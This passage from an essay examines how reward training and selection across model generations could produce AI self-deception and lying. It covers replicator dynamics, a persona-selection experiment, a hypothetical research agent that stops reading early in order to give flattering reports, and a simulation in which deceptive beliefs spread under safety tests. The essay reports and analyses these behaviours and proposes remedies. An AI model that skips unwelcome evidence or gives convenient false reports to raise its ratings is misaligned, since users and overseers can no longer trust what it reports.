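Growth is slow at first, fastest when "yes" reaches 50%, and slow again near 100%. A bacterial strain that started at 10% and grew at a rate of 1 while its rival grew at 0.5 would follow the same curve.

Ordinary gradient training doesn't quite follow it. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, show that the ordinary gradient changes each score at the rate πₐ(rₐ − r̄), so a rare option gains very slowly. With two options:

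dπ/dt = 2π²(1 − π)² × (difference in reward)

| Starting share of "yes" | Time to reach 50%, natural gradient | Time to reach 50%, ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.4 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 108 |

The units of time depend on the step size, so the times are best compared within each column. Starting from 1% instead of 10% roughly doubles the time taken under the natural gradient, but makes it eight times as long under the ordinary gradient.

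Barzdukas and colleagues also proved that if two options are equally good and better than all the others, the ordinary gradient increases the lead of whichever was more common at the start. This could matter for self-deception. Suppose the assistant answers honestly 80% of the time, knowingly lies 15% of the time and sincerely makes the same false claim 5% of the time. The lie and the error earn the same reward, which is higher than the reward for honesty. Under the replicator equation, honest answers die out while lies remain three times as common as errors. Under the ordinary gradient, the ratio of lies to errors grows. Whether training produces liars or believers would then depend heavily on which was more common beforehand.

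According to *Wasserstein Flow Meets Replicator Dynamics* (2021), PPO, a widely used reward-training method, also takes the form of the replicator equation when its steps become very small. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) derives a related rule for neural networks, in which the scores depend on shared weights.

Those shared weights are a large part of what the basic equation leaves out. When two bacterial strains compete, one can grow without changing the other's traits. In a network, an update that makes "yes" more likely for televisions can also change its answers about fridges. The equation also leaves out mutation, so an answer with zero probability stays at zero, while a network can produce answers it has never given before.

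Selection also doesn't always bring steady improvement. *Momentum Accelerates Evolutionary Dynamics* (2020) notes that the replicator equation follows a gradient only in special cases. When the success of each type depends on which others are present, as in rock-paper-scissors, each type's share of the population can rise and fall in a cycle. A liar and a lie detector that adapt to each other might also cycle.

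The equation describes how often an answer appears but not what produces it. A "yes" counts the same whether the assistant believes the claim or is lying. The equation therefore shows that selection and reward can spread convenient claims in the same way, but it can't show that either produces convenient beliefs.

### Painful thoughts and rewarded answers

AI training differs most from human learning in how it rewards individual thoughts. On Byrnes's account, the brain assigns valence to each thought as it occurs, so the man drops the thought of his bills before he does anything about them. In AI training, a grader usually sees only the finished answer. No step in the model's reasoning has to feel bad, and the model isn't penalised for an unwelcome thought if its answer scores well.

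Reward can still shape the reasoning, because the update makes everything the model wrote before a successful answer more likely. Barzdukas and colleagues demonstrated this clearly with a small language model, which they first trained to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. As Alice, it answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, and as Bob it did the reverse. It announced the character's name before each answer and chose each name about half the time.

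The researchers then rewarded the model for correct answers to questions labelled A. They gave no reward for either name, but the model came to introduce itself as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions, although the questions themselves were identical. In another version, the two characters reasoned in English and Chinese instead of giving names, and training on either label also made the model worse on the other.

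The experiment shows that rewarding an answer can also select the text that leads up to it. If a model's false but popular answers usually followed a thought such as "the listing doesn't actually rule this out", training could strengthen that thought along with the answer. The researchers built these characters in deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often such selection happens in ordinary training.

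Some training methods come closer to valence. PPO, for example, usually trains a critic, a component that estimates how much reward to expect from a partly finished output. If a sentence lowers the critic's estimate, training can discourage that sentence rather than the whole answer. But the critic is normally used during training, while valence steers a person's thoughts as they occur.

An agent could also learn to avoid bad news without anything like dread. Suppose a research agent has one document left to read, which contains bad news 40% of the time. Users rate a cheerful report 8 and a gloomy one 5. If the agent reads the document and reports it honestly, its average rating is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 5 = 6.8. If it stops early and always gives a cheerful report, it gets 8, so training reinforces stopping. Suppose instead that users wait to see how things turn out, and rate a cheerful report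 1 if it proves wrong. Stopping early then averages 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 1 = 5.2, which is less than 6.8, so training reinforces reading on.

The man's outcome depended on whether his brain connected the late fee with putting the bill in the drawer, while the agent's depends on when the grader gives the score. The outcomes are similar, but the agent's problem is easier to fix. Developers can delay the score or check the agent's report against the document it didn't read, but nobody can easily make a late fee arrive on the day a man puts the bill away.

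### Whether every capable AI will have some motivated reasoning

Byrnes expects motivated reasoning in AI systems even if nobody rewards them for fooling anyone. He argues that if a system can use its intelligence and motivation to direct its own thinking, including what to study next, its desires will affect what evidence it sees and which ideas it pursues. He doubts that a system without this ability could do innovative science as well as people can. In 2023 he put GPT-4 among the systems that lack it. Later agents that decide what to look up and when to stop seem to have it.

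Byrnes's prediction differs from von Hippel and Trivers's. If self-deception exists only because it helps people persuade others, an AI system that never had to persuade anyone should have no tendency to deceive itself. Byrnes thinks the evolutionary explanation probably accounts for some human self-deception, but he expects the tendency in any system whose wants direct its thoughts. Researchers could test this by training an agent on long projects with no audience, scoring only whether the final product works, and checking whether it puts off the tests it is most likely to fail.

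One of Byrnes's readers objected that a developer could separate planning from fault-finding in an AI system. The engineer in the earlier example soon stopped looking for flaws because each thought about them totalled −4. People can't easily change how they feel about failure, but a developer might build in a switch between the two modes. In fault-finding mode, an imagined failure would add 3 instead of subtracting 3, so each thought would total +2 and the system would keep looking.

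Byrnes doubts that this would work, though he says his confidence is low. Good thinking may mix planning and fault-finding too closely for a switch to separate them. A system also needs a common measure of their value to decide how much time to give each, and its preference for the plan to succeed could bias that decision. He thinks a flexible set of learned habits, such as imagining how each plan might go wrong, would work better.

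Developers could go further and use a separate model that is rewarded only for finding real flaws, like a red team in a company. This would remove most of that model's incentive to overlook flaws. But if the planning model decides when to call the flaw-finding model and whether to act on its report, it can still ignore the flaws. The separation works best when somebody else makes those decisions, which is much easier to arrange for a finished plan than for each thought that leads to it.

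Byrnes's argument shows that desires can affect beliefs, but not that they affect them much. He expects a sufficiently intelligent system to see the value of accurate beliefs and learn habits that correct for the problem. Another reader suggested training AI systems on forecasting tournaments, where a false belief directly lowers the score. Byrnes liked the idea, as long as forecasting wasn't the system's only motivation. Such training would make more of the system's beliefs like the one about the umbrella, where an error soon has bad consequences.

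### Selection between generations of models

Besides using gradient training, developers shape AI systems by keeping some models, discarding others, and reusing the designs, weights or data of those they keep. This process is much closer to genetic selection than gradient training is. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulated how it could change a population of models over repeated safety tests.

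Each simulated model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has two numbers attached. One is how good the belief looks on the test, and the other is how much good or harm it really does. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it looks good but does harm. If ρ is the correlation between the two numbers, then in the simplest version the expected share of deceptive beliefs at the start is:

share = 1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π

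The deceptive share, meaning the share of beliefs that looked good on the test but did harm, was initially 25% if the test was unrelated to real value, about 10% if the correlation was 0.8, and zero if the correlation was perfect. Models with better test scores were then more likely to be the parents of the next generation. Under this selection, the deceptive share rose to about 35% with an uninformative test but stayed at zero with a perfect one, because in that case no belief that looked good did harm.

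In a more realistic version, Eicher drew the beliefs from benign, neutral and deceptive groups. When the deceptive group supplied 10% of the beliefs at the start, deceptive beliefs made up 32% at the end. Comparing these figures overstates the increase, because the 10% covers only the deceptive group, while the 32% covers every belief that looks good and does harm, including some from the neutral group.

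Eicher then compared several remedies with an unchanged test. Making the evaluators steadily better at telling good beliefs from bad reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points, but the models' test scores fell. Rewriting the questions to target common deceptive beliefs lowered the models' real value. When Eicher combined both measures with random mutation of the models' beliefs, the deceptive share fell by 8.7 points, real value rose and test scores held steady. Eicher didn't test the measures in pairs, so it isn't clear that all three are necessary.

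The simulation covers competition between whole models across generations, so it can't predict how a gradient step changes a single model. Its beliefs are pairs of numbers, and nothing in a simulated model records which of its beliefs are false, so "deceptive" covers sincere errors as well as lies. Real developers may treat the two very differently. If they discard only the models they catch lying, they create the pressure towards sincere falsehood that Hendrycks and Carlsmith warned about.
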